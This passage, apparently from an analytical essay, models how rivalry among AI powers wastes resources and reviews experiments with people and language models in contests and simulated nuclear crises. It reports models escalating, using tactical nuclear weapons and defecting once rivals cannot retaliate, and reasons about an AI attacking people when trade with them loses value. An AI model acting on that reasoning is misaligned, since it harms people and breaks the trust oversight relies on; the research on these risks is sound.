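Equal rivals waste the most in these models, but a space race might not stay equal. If two groups can see each other's plans, Sandberg expects the richer one to win everything. It can use its extra resources to send a slightly faster probe to each of its rival's targets. If the poorer group concentrates on a few stars, the richer group can concentrate on the same ones. The poorer group's best hopes are secrecy and luck, as in an all-pay auction where both sides bid at random.

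The lead might come from a race much closer to Earth. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the EA Forum, considers a race to build a Dyson swarm, a huge array of solar collectors around the Sun. The collectors would power the mining and manufacturing that made more collectors, so a small early lead would grow quickly. According to the post, a rival that started four years late would need about 80 times the first mover's initial investment to catch up, or $40 billion if the first mover had spent $500 million.

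Rivals who built swarms of solar collectors at the same time could waste resources by shading each other. Each would gain by moving its collectors closer to the Sun than the other's, until heat kept both from moving any closer. If one side won control of the Sun's energy before anyone left for the stars, it could keep others from leaving, and there would be no race for the galaxy.

### Guarding the stars

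A race for empty stars ends when none are left, but the winners may then have to defend their stars. Sandberg assumes they won't have to. An owner about to lose a star could destroy its resources, leaving the invader with less than it used in the attack. An invader that wanted the resources would therefore stay away if it believed the owner would do this.

According to *3 stages of competition*, owners would probably need more than a threat to protect their star systems, but defence would still have the advantage. A cloud of debris around a system could absorb the first shots and warn the defender of others. The defender could also repair damage with nearby materials. An attacker 100 light-years away would have to aim using a century-old view of the system, then wait a century after the attack arrived to learn whether it had worked. The post's guess is that defenders need a fifth as many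 resources as attackers, or perhaps only a twentieth.

The guns-versus-butter formula for rivals who guard their own output shows how much such an advantage would matter. With m = 1, equal neighbours put 25% of their resources into arms if a unit of arms is five times as effective at guarding as at seizing, and 9% if it is twenty times as effective. Both shares are far larger than the share needed to make the probes faster, so an armed peace between settled stars could waste much more than the race to reach them.

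The guesses are one person's judgement about weapons that nobody has built. Distance might also make attacks so unattractive that neighbours could almost ignore each other. The contestable share (θ) and the loss would then both be close to zero.

### Using resources too early

Rivalry could also destroy value by making powers use their resources too soon. Computers can do more with each unit of energy when their surroundings are colder, and the universe will keep cooling for a very long time. Sandberg cites an estimate that using resources too early could lose a factor of 10³⁰. If that is right, two powers could use their stars for exactly what they want and still lose almost all of the possible value by using them too early.

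A patient power that fears losing its stars should still rarely use them early, because it has so much to gain from waiting. Even if it had only a one in a thousand chance of keeping a star until the universe was cold, waiting would be worth 10²⁷ times as much as using the star immediately. Powers that care mostly about the near future, or that have to burn energy continually for defence, are more likely to use their stars early.

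Overall, Sandberg concludes that large-scale settlement need not waste a significant share of resources, but that early conflict or bad incentives could still lead to massive losses.

### Copying a rival's strategy

The waste also affects who gets what remains. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines that people control 99% of the world's resources and an AI with other goals controls 1%. It seems natural to hope that people would end up with about 99% of the universe.

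The argument for this relies on symmetry. The people can be divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy the AI might use to gain influence, a group of people of similar size has an equivalent. If so, each group should gain as much influence over the future as the AI does. For example, an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and a group that wants to fill it with happy people could send the same probes to the same stars and differ only in what they eventually built there.

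The symmetry argument holds only if total resources are fixed, so that whatever one side loses, another gains. It fails when rivals can destroy resources. Christiano gives the example of a group with 1% of the resources that threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. If it carries out the threat, it loses 1 unit out of 100 and everyone else loses 99. The majority can't copy this strategy, because it would be threatening to destroy its own 99 units to take one more.

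A reckless power can win even without making a threat. Suppose two powers could each launch untested self-replicating machines, with a 60% chance of winning the galaxy for the power that launches them and a 40% chance of ruining it for everyone. Both powers value their own victory at 90. The careful power values its rival's victory at 60, because the rival would at least build something worthwhile, while the reckless power values its rival's victory at 0. The careful power moves first and can launch, wait or give up. If it waits, the reckless power has the same choice, and if both wait, each has an even chance of winning.

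The reckless power would launch, since that is worth 0.6 × 90 = 54 to it and waiting is worth only 45. The careful power can predict this, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 60 = 36 to it, launching is worth 54, and giving up is worth 60. It gives up, although it had the same machines and chance of success as its rival. Nothing is destroyed, so this doesn't count as a loss from conflict, but the careful power gets none of the galaxy.

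How often such threats would arise depends on whether small groups could do that much damage. *3 stages of competition* lists hypothetical dangers that might destroy many star systems, including vacuum decay, a change in the laws of physics that would spread at the speed of light. Nobody knows whether any of these disasters is physically possible, but if a billion independent star systems each had a one in a million chance of causing one, the expected number would be a thousand.

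Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, including threats and recklessness, and concludes that it isn't really true but is close enough to be a useful starting point. He thinks recklessness probably matters less than deliberate attempts to kill everyone. A majority may also be able to stop a dangerous minority instead of copying it. That would be easier on Earth than between stars, where a minority's probes might already be out of reach.

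### Rivals who want only to expand

Most powers would regard a burned galaxy as a loss. They might burn one to stay competitive, but they would all prefer an agreement not to. But some powers might care only about expanding and using resources as quickly as possible. Such a power would burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, and other powers would have little to offer it in return for slowing down.

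In the contest for a second galaxy, an expansionist power would burn all of its half of the first. An ordinary rival would then do best to burn about 0.21 of a galaxy. It would win 29% of the second galaxy and end up with 0.59 of a galaxy, compared with 0.75 if it faced another ordinary power. Together, the expansionist and its rival would burn 35% of the two galaxies, compared with 25% for two ordinary powers.

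An ordinary power might do better over a longer race by copying the expansionist. It could tell its probes to spread as fast as possible and to build what it valued only after the race was over. The extra instructions would take up almost no space. Even if they slowed the probes by one part in a trillion, the probes would be only a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years. Random delays would matter more. The disadvantage also couldn't grow forever, because the expansion of the universe puts most galaxies permanently out of reach.

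The probes would also have to keep their original goals. Hanson's model assumes that colonists' values vary or change enough for selection to act on them. But computers can compare copies of their instructions and correct errors, so a patient power might prevent such changes. If it couldn't, some of its colonies might become expansionist and overtake the rest.

A patient power that copies an expansionist's strategy has to burn resources too. If each hop doubled the radius of settled space, both powers would burn everything they owned at each hop. By the time no territory was left to claim, together they would have burned an eighth of all resources, and each would own about 44%. The patient power could then start using its share, while the expansionist would burn its own. If hops were shorter, the patient power would usually want to keep some of its resources at each hop, which would give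 the expansionist a larger share of the new territory.

The patient power would consider more than half of the universe lost, but the expansionist would disagree because it wanted to burn its share. Only the eighth of the universe that both powers burned in the race could count as a loss from competition, and the expansionist might not consider even that a loss.

Since others can't easily bargain with a power like this, they might try to prevent anyone from creating one. They would need to watch and restrain every group that could launch a probe, which would require either very strong cooperation or something close to a singleton. They would also need to act early. Sandberg points out that powers can't enforce agreements over large enough distances, so bad rules at the start could cause waste that nobody could later stop.

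## What people, states and language models do in contests

The formulas assume that each rival works out its best reply and acts on it. Researchers cannot observe AI powers competing for galaxies, but they have studied how people compete for a few dollars, how much states spend on arms, and how language models act in simulated crises.

### People in laboratory contests

The most common experiment is Tullock's contest with m = 1, played for real money. Millner and Pratt ran the first one in 1989, with pairs of people competing for $8. In equilibrium, each person would have spent $2. On average people spent significantly more, and the amounts varied widely between people even though they all faced the same problem.

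Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 experiments of this kind. People spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount in 28 of them, and the median excess was 72%. Two rivals who overspent by that much would use up 86% of the prize, instead of the 50% they would use up in equilibrium. In several experiments, the average player lost money by competing.

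For two rivals, 72% is probably too high, because many of the experiments had more players and overspending grows with their number. Sheremeta's statistical model predicts an excess of 22% when two players each start with as much money as the prize is worth and face a new opponent every round. One experiment in the review compared groups of different sizes:

| Players (N) | Share of prize spent in equilibrium | Excess over equilibrium | Share of prize actually spent |
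|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 30% | 65% |
| 4 | 75% | 61% | 121% |
| 9 | 89% | 230% | 293% |

With m = 1, rivals' total spending under the formula never exceeds the value of the prize, but nine real people together spent almost three times that value.

In *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, Chowdhury and Marini (2023) reanalysed the same data and found that each extra player adds about 21 percentage points to the excess. People who play only once overspend by about 45 points more than people who play repeatedly against changing opponents, which suggests that practice reduces overspending. But all 30 experiments took place in five Western countries, and the analysis weights small and large experiments equally.

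The formulas are better at predicting what makes spending rise or fall. Most of these predictions hold up in the laboratory, according to *Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018). For example, people spend more when the prize is larger, and mismatched rivals compete less hard than evenly matched ones.

### Why people overspend

One explanation is that people make mistakes. In one of Sheremeta's experiments, four players competed for a prize of 120, and each would have spent 22.5 in equilibrium. People who could spend up to 60 spent 29.3 on average, and people who could spend up to 40 spent 21.0. If they had picked amounts at random, they would have averaged 30 and 20. This doesn't prove that they were guessing, since people with more money may spend it more freely.

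Mistakes of this kind also do little harm to the person who makes them. Suppose two players compete for 100 and one spends the equilibrium amount of 25. If the other spends 50, its expected profit falls only from 25 to 16.7. A player who sees only wins and losses could take a long time to notice the loss. People overspend less when the prize is shared in proportion to spending, which makes the effect of each choice easier to see.

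Some people also enjoy winning. After 30 rounds of a contest, Sheremeta offered players one more with a prize worth nothing, and over 40% of them paid for a chance to win. If winning is worth an extra w to each player, the equilibrium is the same as for a prize of V + w. With V = 100 and w = 30, two rivals would spend 65 between them, which matches the first row of the table. By their own values, they would still lose only half of the total, because winning the prize of 100 would be worth 130 to the winner.

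A desire to do better than others is more wasteful. In another experiment, 67% of players behaved as if they cared both about their own earnings and about earning more than their opponents. Suppose two rivals care only about the gap between their payoffs. Each unit of arms then widens the gap by raising one side's expected winnings and also by lowering the other's. With m = 1, each spends V/2 instead of V/4, and together they use up the whole prize. States that measure their security by their lead over a rival could overspend for the same reason.

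Much more capable AIs should make fewer mistakes. If they also didn't value winning for its own sake, two rivals would waste 50% of the prize instead of 65%, and nine would waste 89% instead of 293%. But developers might train AIs to value winning, for example by making them compete against each other and rewarding the winners.

Making fewer mistakes wouldn't necessarily make AIs less wasteful than people, because people often avoid the contest altogether when they can. Sheremeta describes experiments in which pairs who were allowed to talk usually spent almost nothing. Other pairs agreed to flip a coin for the prize, and many kept to the result even though nothing forced the loser to accept it. Two AIs that calculated perfectly but didn't trust such agreements would waste half the prize, while two people might waste hardly any of it. But the stakes in these experiments were small, and a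 broken promise cost the other player only a few dollars.

### Escalation in a live auction

Whether rivals keep the peace may also depend on decisiveness, or how reliably the higher spender wins. In *Decisiveness, peace, and inequality in games of conflict*, Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues (2017) designed two games to study this, in which players with unequal productive resources meet repeatedly. In the noisy game, relative spending sets each side's chance of winning, and in the decisive game, the higher spender always wins. The single-round formulas predict more arming in the decisive game, but they don't account for any peace that players build over many rounds.

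Such a peace was rare in a much larger experiment, reported in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation* (Ferraz and Houf, 2026). In it, 1,395 people played 30 rounds of a live all-pay auction for 100 points. Players could raise their bids by 5 points at a time, and both the winner and the loser paid their final bids. Suppose one player has bid 95 and the other 100. The lower bidder loses 95 by quitting, but only 5 by bidding 105 and winning. The other player then faces the same choice, so the bidding can go far beyond the prize's value.

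For the median pair, the winning bid averaged 50 points. For 14.2% of pairs, it averaged more than the prize was worth, and for 3.8% it averaged at least twice its value. These figures exclude the loser's payment. A few runaway contests can therefore account for much of the total waste, and a forecast based on the typical pair would miss them.

Only 14.9% of human pairs ended with both players in profit. Some did this by taking turns to win at low prices. When one player was an AI, the share fell to 5.1%, even though prices were lower. Ferraz and Houf had trained their AIs, which were not language models, on the bids of 206 human pairs. Both players made a profit in only 28 of those pairs, so the training data contained few examples of a successful truce. More capable systems could have the same weakness if their training data contained many conflicts and few settlements.

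The median price also depended on what Ferraz and Houf told people about their opponent. Telling them that they faced or might face a human raised it by 6.7 points, whatever the opponent really was. Telling them that the opponent was or might be an AI trained to play optimally lowered it by 8.8 points. Describing the opponent only as "an AI" had no detectable effect.

### What states spend on arms

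States spend a far smaller share of their resources on their armed forces than people spend in laboratory contests. According to SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks military budgets, the world spent $2,887 billion on its armed forces in 2025, or 2.5% of its economic output. The United States spent 3.1% and China an estimated 1.7%.

In the guns-versus-butter model with two equal rivals and m = 1, the share of resources spent on arms is θ/2. To produce a figure of 2.5%, the contestable share, θ, would have to be 5%. If rivals could seize everything, they would spend 50%, which is 20 times the real figure. The answer depends on the other inputs:

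| Assumption | Contestable share (θ) needed for 2.5% |
|---|---|
| Two rivals, m = 0.70 (Hwang's estimate for the seventeenth century) | 7.1% |
| Two rivals, m = 1 | 5.0% |
| Two rivals, m = 3.42 (Hwang's estimate for World War II) | 1.5% |
| Ten rivals, m = 1 | 2.8% |

A low contestable share is plausible. Much of a rich country's output depends on skilled people, working institutions and foreign trade, which an invader would struggle to capture intact. Alliances also reduce the number of separate rivals. NATO's 32 members account for 55% of the world's military spending and arm mostly against outsiders.

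But the same spending could have another explanation. States usually settle their disputes without fighting, and arms may have little influence on the terms. Two rivals would also spend 2.5% if everything were contestable but the division weight, γ, were only 0.026, or if 10% were contestable and γ were 0.49. Nuclear weapons could keep γ low, because it is hard to demand a larger share by threatening a war that would leave little to win.

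The explanation matters because AI could change one of these numbers without changing the other. Suppose θ is now 10% and γ is 0.49. If automation made half of all output easy to seize, raising θ to 50%, and γ stayed the same, arming would rise from 2.5% of resources to 14%. AI powers might therefore devote a much larger share of their resources to arming than today's states do, even if they settled disputes in the same way.

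Military budgets are also an imperfect measure of arming. They include some spending that has little to do with foreign rivals, and they leave out private guards and most of what companies spend to protect their computers.

### What peacetime budgets leave out

Ukraine spent 3.7% of its output on its military in 2016 and 40% in 2025. With m = 1, the model matches these figures only if the contestable share was about 7% in 2016 and 80% in 2025, but Ukraine's factories and farmland did not become ten times easier to seize in those years. A state's military spending while it expects peace to last can be a poor guide to what it would give up in a war.

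Russia spent 7.5% of its output on its military in 2025. By SIPRI's figures, its economy was about twelve times the size of Ukraine's, but its military spending was 2.3 times as large. This fits the weaker form of the paradox of power, in which the poorer side makes up some of the gap by spending a larger share of its resources on fighting. The comparison understates the resources on Ukraine's side, because SIPRI counts foreign military aid as spending by the donor.

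None of these figures includes the people killed or the cities destroyed. The risk of a major war is also part of the loss from rivalry, even in years without one. If each year carried a 1% chance of a war that would halve the world's output for ten years, the expected loss would be 0.01 × 0.5 × 10, or 5% of a year's output. That is twice what the world spends on its armed forces, so military spending would be only a third of the total loss.

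Even if the chance of such a war were 1% each year, 80 years would pass without one 45% of the time. So we can't tell from the record since 1945 whether the expected loss from war is much smaller or much larger than military spending.

For AI powers, the evidence from states is mainly a reason not to assume that everything is contestable. It is much weaker as a forecast, because spending is probably kept low by things that might not protect an economy that ran on machines, such as workers whom a conqueror can't easily replace.

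### Language models in contests and bargaining games

Researchers have tested language models in many games, but seldom in contests. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, reviewed fifteen studies that compare language models with people and found none that used Tullock contests or all-pay auctions. In the games the studies did use, models were usually fairer or more cooperative than people, or closer to the Nash equilibrium. Teo suggests that models do well in famous games partly because the solutions were in their training data. If so, their behaviour in textbook games may not carry over to a new kind of conflict.

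Results from related games suggest that stronger models waste less. In *Cattle Trade* (2026), a game of bidding and bluffing, the best players paid 600 to 750 coins for each complete set of cards, while a weak model paid 1,193. *Not Yet* (2026) reports that people still did better than models in a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide their forces among several battlefields.

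*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games and recorded 826,990 decisions. The games included an all-pay auction, which Affonso groups with three other competitive games. The models behaved similarly when they had to compete, but very differently when they could cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play once.

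These rates imply very different losses. In Affonso's version of the game, two players who both cooperate get 3 points each. If both defect, they get 1 each, and if only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If two players each cooperated at a fixed rate, whatever the other did, they would lose 65% of the best possible total at GPT-5 Nano's rate, 34% at the human rate and 12% at Claude Opus 4.6's rate. Most models do respond to what their opponent does, so the real losses would differ.

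Newer models were not consistently more or less cooperative than older ones. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. A model's cooperation was more closely related to which company trained it than to its size or reasoning ability. Neither trend is therefore a sound basis for predicting how a much more capable system will behave.

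A model's cooperation can also depend on whether its opponent can still punish it. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds, but never in the tenth and last. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. An AI power with a decisive advantage would be in a similar position to a player in the last round, since its rivals could no longer retaliate. Its good behaviour before that point would be weak evidence of what it would do afterwards.

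Affonso changed the names and order of the options at random, but did not run large-scale tests of other ways to describe the games. The strongest models also played each version only once, against opponents that followed fixed rules. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that models tended to cooperate in two competitive games instead of settling on the Nash equilibrium, but that the results depended on the prompt and the model.

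Results from bargaining experiments are more hopeful. In *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had language models play the ultimatum game and varied the stakes and the type of opponent. Some models made the offers that would maximise their own profit, some behaved like people, and some gave away a very large share. An earlier version of the paper reports offers of more than half the money and finds that models gave up even more when they thought a human would respond.

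The models' stated reasoning suggests they made these offers to avoid rejection. If the other side accepts a generous offer, no value is lost to conflict. But a model that gives in so easily would invite threats, and its owner might replace it with one that bargains harder.

Language models can also keep spending on a losing option, as people do in the live auction. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), which used older models, pairs that deliberated as equals kept investing in a failing option 99% of the time. When one model only advised the other, the rate was 46%. How an organisation arranges its AIs may therefore matter as much as which models it uses.

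### Language models in simulated crises

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) reduced a crisis to a game in which every player either attacks or does nothing in each period. The game ends as soon as anyone attacks. The best outcome for a player is to attack a peaceful rival, and the worst is to be attacked while doing nothing. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model each played 20 games under each of four conditions, for a total of 320.

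| Condition | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of periods | 65% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players who know there are exactly ten periods | 100% |
| Two players who can send each other messages | 42.5% |

Almost all the wars in the basic game began in the first period, before either side had done anything to provoke the other. Messages helped even though they weren't binding, as they do in experiments with people.

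War may have been more common with three players only because more players could start one, so the result may not show that multipolar worlds are less stable. In the basic game, two players kept the peace 35% of the time. If three players each decided independently and were as likely to attack as before, they would keep the peace about 21% of the time. The other 79% of games would end in war, close to the 81.3% that Chupilkin observed. This check is rough because some models attacked much more readily than others.

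In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated longer and more detailed crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. In each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match what they had announced. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

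Claude used at least tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation's random accidents escalated a smaller attack. Threats made the other side escalate more often than they made it comply.

Deadlines appeared to have a large effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Its share of wins rose from 0% to 75% with a deadline, because opponents that expected restraint from its earlier play were unprepared when it attacked near the end. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

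In all 21 games, no model used any of the eight options that involved giving something up, which ranged from a small concession to surrender. The models sometimes reduced their level of violence, but never below the level where they had started.

Rivals who never concede can end up fighting even when both would prefer a deal. In the earlier example, where φ = 0.8 and side 1 has a 70% chance of winning, side 1 would attack if side 2 insisted on an equal split. The war would destroy 20 of the 100 units, although a concession of 6 units would have prevented it.

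Payne's games were built around crises, and every game produced a winner, so the models may have treated them as games to win. Models were more restrained in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to recommend a course of action to a state. Each model answered 9,514 prompts five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

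In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of the time. Most of these answers were threats. Gemini recommended actual strikes most often, but only 1.9% of the time. A model with that chance of striking on each turn would strike in only 26% of games lasting 16 turns, about the average length of Payne's games. The gap between that figure and the rate in Payne's games suggests that a long struggle against an opponent that keeps escalating is more dangerous than answers to single questions indicate.

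The answers were also unstable, with all five runs agreeing on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models were most likely to recommend nuclear options when they advised North Korea, and three became more likely to do so after Jensen and colleagues added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike. The researchers also cite work on the effect of language. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

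*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found a similar sensitivity in eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a simulated dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt emphasised coercion and much less when it emphasised norms. Escalation here included harsh words and economic pressure as well as military moves.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier wargame in which older models all escalated and none de-escalated during the simulation. So progress in AI has not by itself removed the tendency to escalate, although the experiments differ too much to show whether it has grown stronger or weaker.

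More capable systems might assess a crisis more accurately and find settlements that these models missed, but their behaviour would still depend on what their owners asked for. If a change in wording can make the same model escalate or hold back, a power that wanted an aggressive AI could probably get one, and its rivals would have to plan for that.

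## What the models imply for safety with many AI powers

Plans for a safe multipolar world can't rely on every AI showing restraint, so they mostly try to make aggression pay less. For N equal rivals who settle their disputes, the earlier results combine into one formula for the share of resources that each spends on arms:

x/R = θγm(N − 1) ÷ [θγm(N − 1) + N − θ(N − 1)]

Suppose there are four AI powers, half of all output is contestable (θ = 0.5), m is 1 and γ is 0.8. Halving each number in turn has these effects:

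| Change | Share of resources spent on arms |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Decisiveness (m) falls from 1 to 0.5 | 19% |
| Contestable share (θ) falls from 50% to 25% | 16% |
| Division weight (γ) falls from 0.8 to 0.4 | 19% |
| Number of rivals (N) falls from four to two | 21% |
| All four changes together | 3% |

No single change comes close to the effect of all four together. Each also has its own way of going wrong.

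### Stronger defence and secure property

Better locks, safer software and assets that stop working when stolen would all lower θ. Software is the hardest case. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect attackers to have the advantage when both sides invest little in finding flaws, and defenders to gain ground as investment grows. If a system has ten flaws, and its owner and an attacker each find one at random, the attacker's flaw is still open 90% of the time. If the owner finds and repairs all ten, every attack fails.

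But the owner has to be extremely thorough. If each side finds nine of the ten flaws, the attacker still has a 90% chance of knowing the one the owner missed.

Defence can also make war more likely by protecting an aggressor from retaliation. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives the example of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear weapons so that both sides stayed vulnerable. Suppose two powers dispute a prize worth 100, each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning a war, and each would lose 30 to retaliation. Each expects 40 from war, so both would accept an equal split. If one builds a perfect shield, it expects 70 from war while the other still expects 40, so no division of the prize can satisfy both.

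Helping everyone defend themselves therefore works best for defences that are useless to an attacker, such as software patches. A missile shield is much riskier, especially if only one side has it.

### Agreed rules for dividing gains

If rivals agree to divide new resources by a fixed rule, extra arms no longer win them a larger share, and γ falls. But if the rivals are unequal, the stronger one may prefer war. With φ = 0.8, it expects more from war than from an equal split once its chance of winning passes 62.5%.

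The rule could give stronger powers larger shares, but that would restore part of the reason to arm. To satisfy a side that has 80% of the arms and an 80% chance of winning, γ would have to be at least 0.47. At that value, two equal rivals would spend about 23% of the prize on arms. Rivals might do better to base shares on something that is hard to inflate, such as today's population or wealth, but a power that later became much stronger would still want to renegotiate.

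### Coalitions and joint projects

Alliances reduce the number of separate rivals, but Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that disputes within alliances also use up resources. An example with a prize of 100 and m = 1 shows how the two effects combine.

Four separate rivals competing for a prize worth 100 spend a total of 75. If they instead form two pairs, the members of the winning pair then compete with each other for the prize. That second contest uses up 50, so each member expects to net only 25 if its pair wins. Each also hopes its partner will do the fighting against the other pair. The two pairs therefore spend only 12.5 fighting each other, and the total falls to 62.5. If all four joined a single alliance and then competed inside it, they would spend 75 again.

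If the members of each pair could commit to splitting the prize equally, the total would fall to 25. An alliance of all four that could commit to an equal split would waste nothing.

AI allies might save less than human ones. Part of the saving in the example comes from members leaving the fighting to their partners. If the two AIs in each pair acted as one against outsiders but still competed over the winnings, the pairs would spend 25 instead of 12.5 fighting each other, which would bring the total to 75, the same as with no alliances.

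Rivals could go further and build one AI together. OscarD, commenting on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of Forethought's essay by finm (2026), suggests that the United States and China build a joint superintelligence over which each keeps some influence. OscarD worries that two separate camps would bring war, threats and a wasteful race to settle space. Michael Dickens replies that countries able to cooperate this closely should agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad consensus on how to make it safe. A joint project would end the rivalry between its owners, but if their one AI turned against people, there would be no other AI of comparable power to stop it.

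### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Rivals could also threaten to sabotage any project that came close to a decisive advantage. Forethought cites a version of this idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues in 2025. If each side can disable the other's AI, a power needs a much larger lead before it can safely break an agreement.

In the models, such a threat lowers φ, which also makes an armed peace less wasteful. For two rivals with θ = 0.5 and m = 1, lowering φ from 0.8 to 0.4 cuts arming from 21% of resources to 12%.

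This saving disappears if the rivals are too likely to carry out the threat. If doing so would destroy half of everything they own, a 19% chance of it would cancel the saving. If only a tenth of output were contestable, the threat would save just 2% of resources, and a 4% chance would cancel that. These figures leave out the benefit of stopping a takeover, which could be much larger.

Deterrence is fragile mainly because a power might gather the technology it needs in secret. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a rival is about to break away. Inspectors detect 80% of real attempts but also raise a false alarm in 5% of the years when nothing is wrong. The chance of a correct alarm is then 4% a year, and the chance of a false one is 4.75%. If every alarm led to sabotage, more than half of the attacks would hit a rival that had kept the agreement, and one real attempt in five would still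 go undetected.

Forethought also discusses AI systems that would retaliate automatically and in proportion to the breach. This would make the threat of retaliation more believable and might prevent a small breach from leading to total war. But each side would have to verify what the other's system would do.

### Contract and property rights for AIs

Threats make war less attractive by increasing the losses each side would expect from it. Trade can do the same by making peace more valuable. Some scholars propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages. They argue that people and AIs with conflicting goals would otherwise each do best to disable the other permanently. With economic rights, they could make many small trades over a long period, and either side would lose all the future gains from trade by attacking. A right not to be harmed would have little effect on its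 own because it wouldn't create these gains.

The argument depends on people having something to sell. Comparative advantage might give them that for a while, as with Thompson's superintelligence, but AI workers can be copied whenever there is hardware to run them, and that hardware may eventually cost less than keeping a person alive.

Even if trade keeps the peace at first, peace could break down long before the trade ends. Suppose trading with people is worth 10 a year to an AI, attacking them would gain it 60, and both sides expect the trade to end in 20 years. At first, the trade is worth 200 to the AI, so it doesn't attack. With five years left, the remaining trade is worth only 50, so the AI would attack. People who foresaw this would have a reason to attack first.

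Property rights could also increase the number of rivals if every AI copy with its own goals could own property. Limiting how many copies may claim rights would reduce this problem, but somebody would have to enforce those limits against AIs that were growing richer and stronger.

### Early deals on shares of the future

Two powers that don't know which of them will gain the advantage could agree now to share the resources they end up with. In Forethought's example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources and have an equal chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Forethought assumes that each country cares about the order of magnitude of its resources, so going from 1 unit to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 10,000. The gamble is then worth the same to each country as a guaranteed 100 units. A deal to split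 the resources equally would give each country 5,000.

The countries would have to sign while they were still uncertain who would win. Both prefer the equal split as long as each has between about an 8% and a 92% chance of winning. A country that was almost sure to win would want a much larger share, and one that had already won would have no reason to share.

The deal is also less attractive if each extra unit of resources loses less of its value as a country gains more. If value rises with the square root of resources, the gamble is worth as much as a guaranteed 2,550 units, and both countries prefer the equal split only if each has between about a 30% and a 70% chance of winning. If value is proportional to resources, the gamble is worth slightly more than 5,000, so the deal helps only if it also prevents arming or war.

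Whichever country gained the advantage would have to give up half of everything to keep its promise. This is an extreme form of the commitment problem. Forethought's proposed solutions include the AI enforcement of treaties discussed earlier. The countries could also grow at the same pace, so that neither could pull far ahead in a single move, or start with a deal that covered only the next 20 years. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. But as a short deal neared its end, both sides might race to strengthen their positions for the next one.

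A deal can be worth making even if it isn't completely reliable. With Forethought's figures, each country would prefer a deal to the gamble even with a 45% chance that the other would cheat and leave it with 1 unit.

People may also sign away too much before they understand what it is worth. In the 1990s, Russia gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth, and most people quickly sold theirs for very little. Forethought suggests limiting how much anyone can commit, perhaps to 10% of their future claims, and allowing people to cancel deals that were clearly unwise when they made them. Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting on finm's summary, suggests agreeing only on general principles and letting wiser people or AIs work out the terms later. That would prevent some mistakes, but the winner could more easily reinterpret a vague promise.

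### Limits on AI development as spending caps

An agreement between labs to limit AI development works like a cap on what each can spend in a contest. In Tullock's contest with m = 1, two equal rivals for a prize of 100 spend 25 each. If both accept a cap of 10, total spending falls from 50 to 20. Each still has an even chance of winning, so each one's expected net gain rises from 25 to 40.

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI proposed shared limits for AI in *People must remain in control of the future*. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman say that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, but they want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules would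 keep cautious labs from falling behind. They don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

A cap on spending can raise total spending when rivals are unequal. The economists Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale showed this for lobbying in *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998). In the earlier all-pay auction between sides that value the prize at 100 and 50, expected spending is 37.5 because the second side often gives up. With a cap of 24, that side can match the most its rival is allowed to spend. Both then spend 24, for a total of 48, and each has an even chance of winning.

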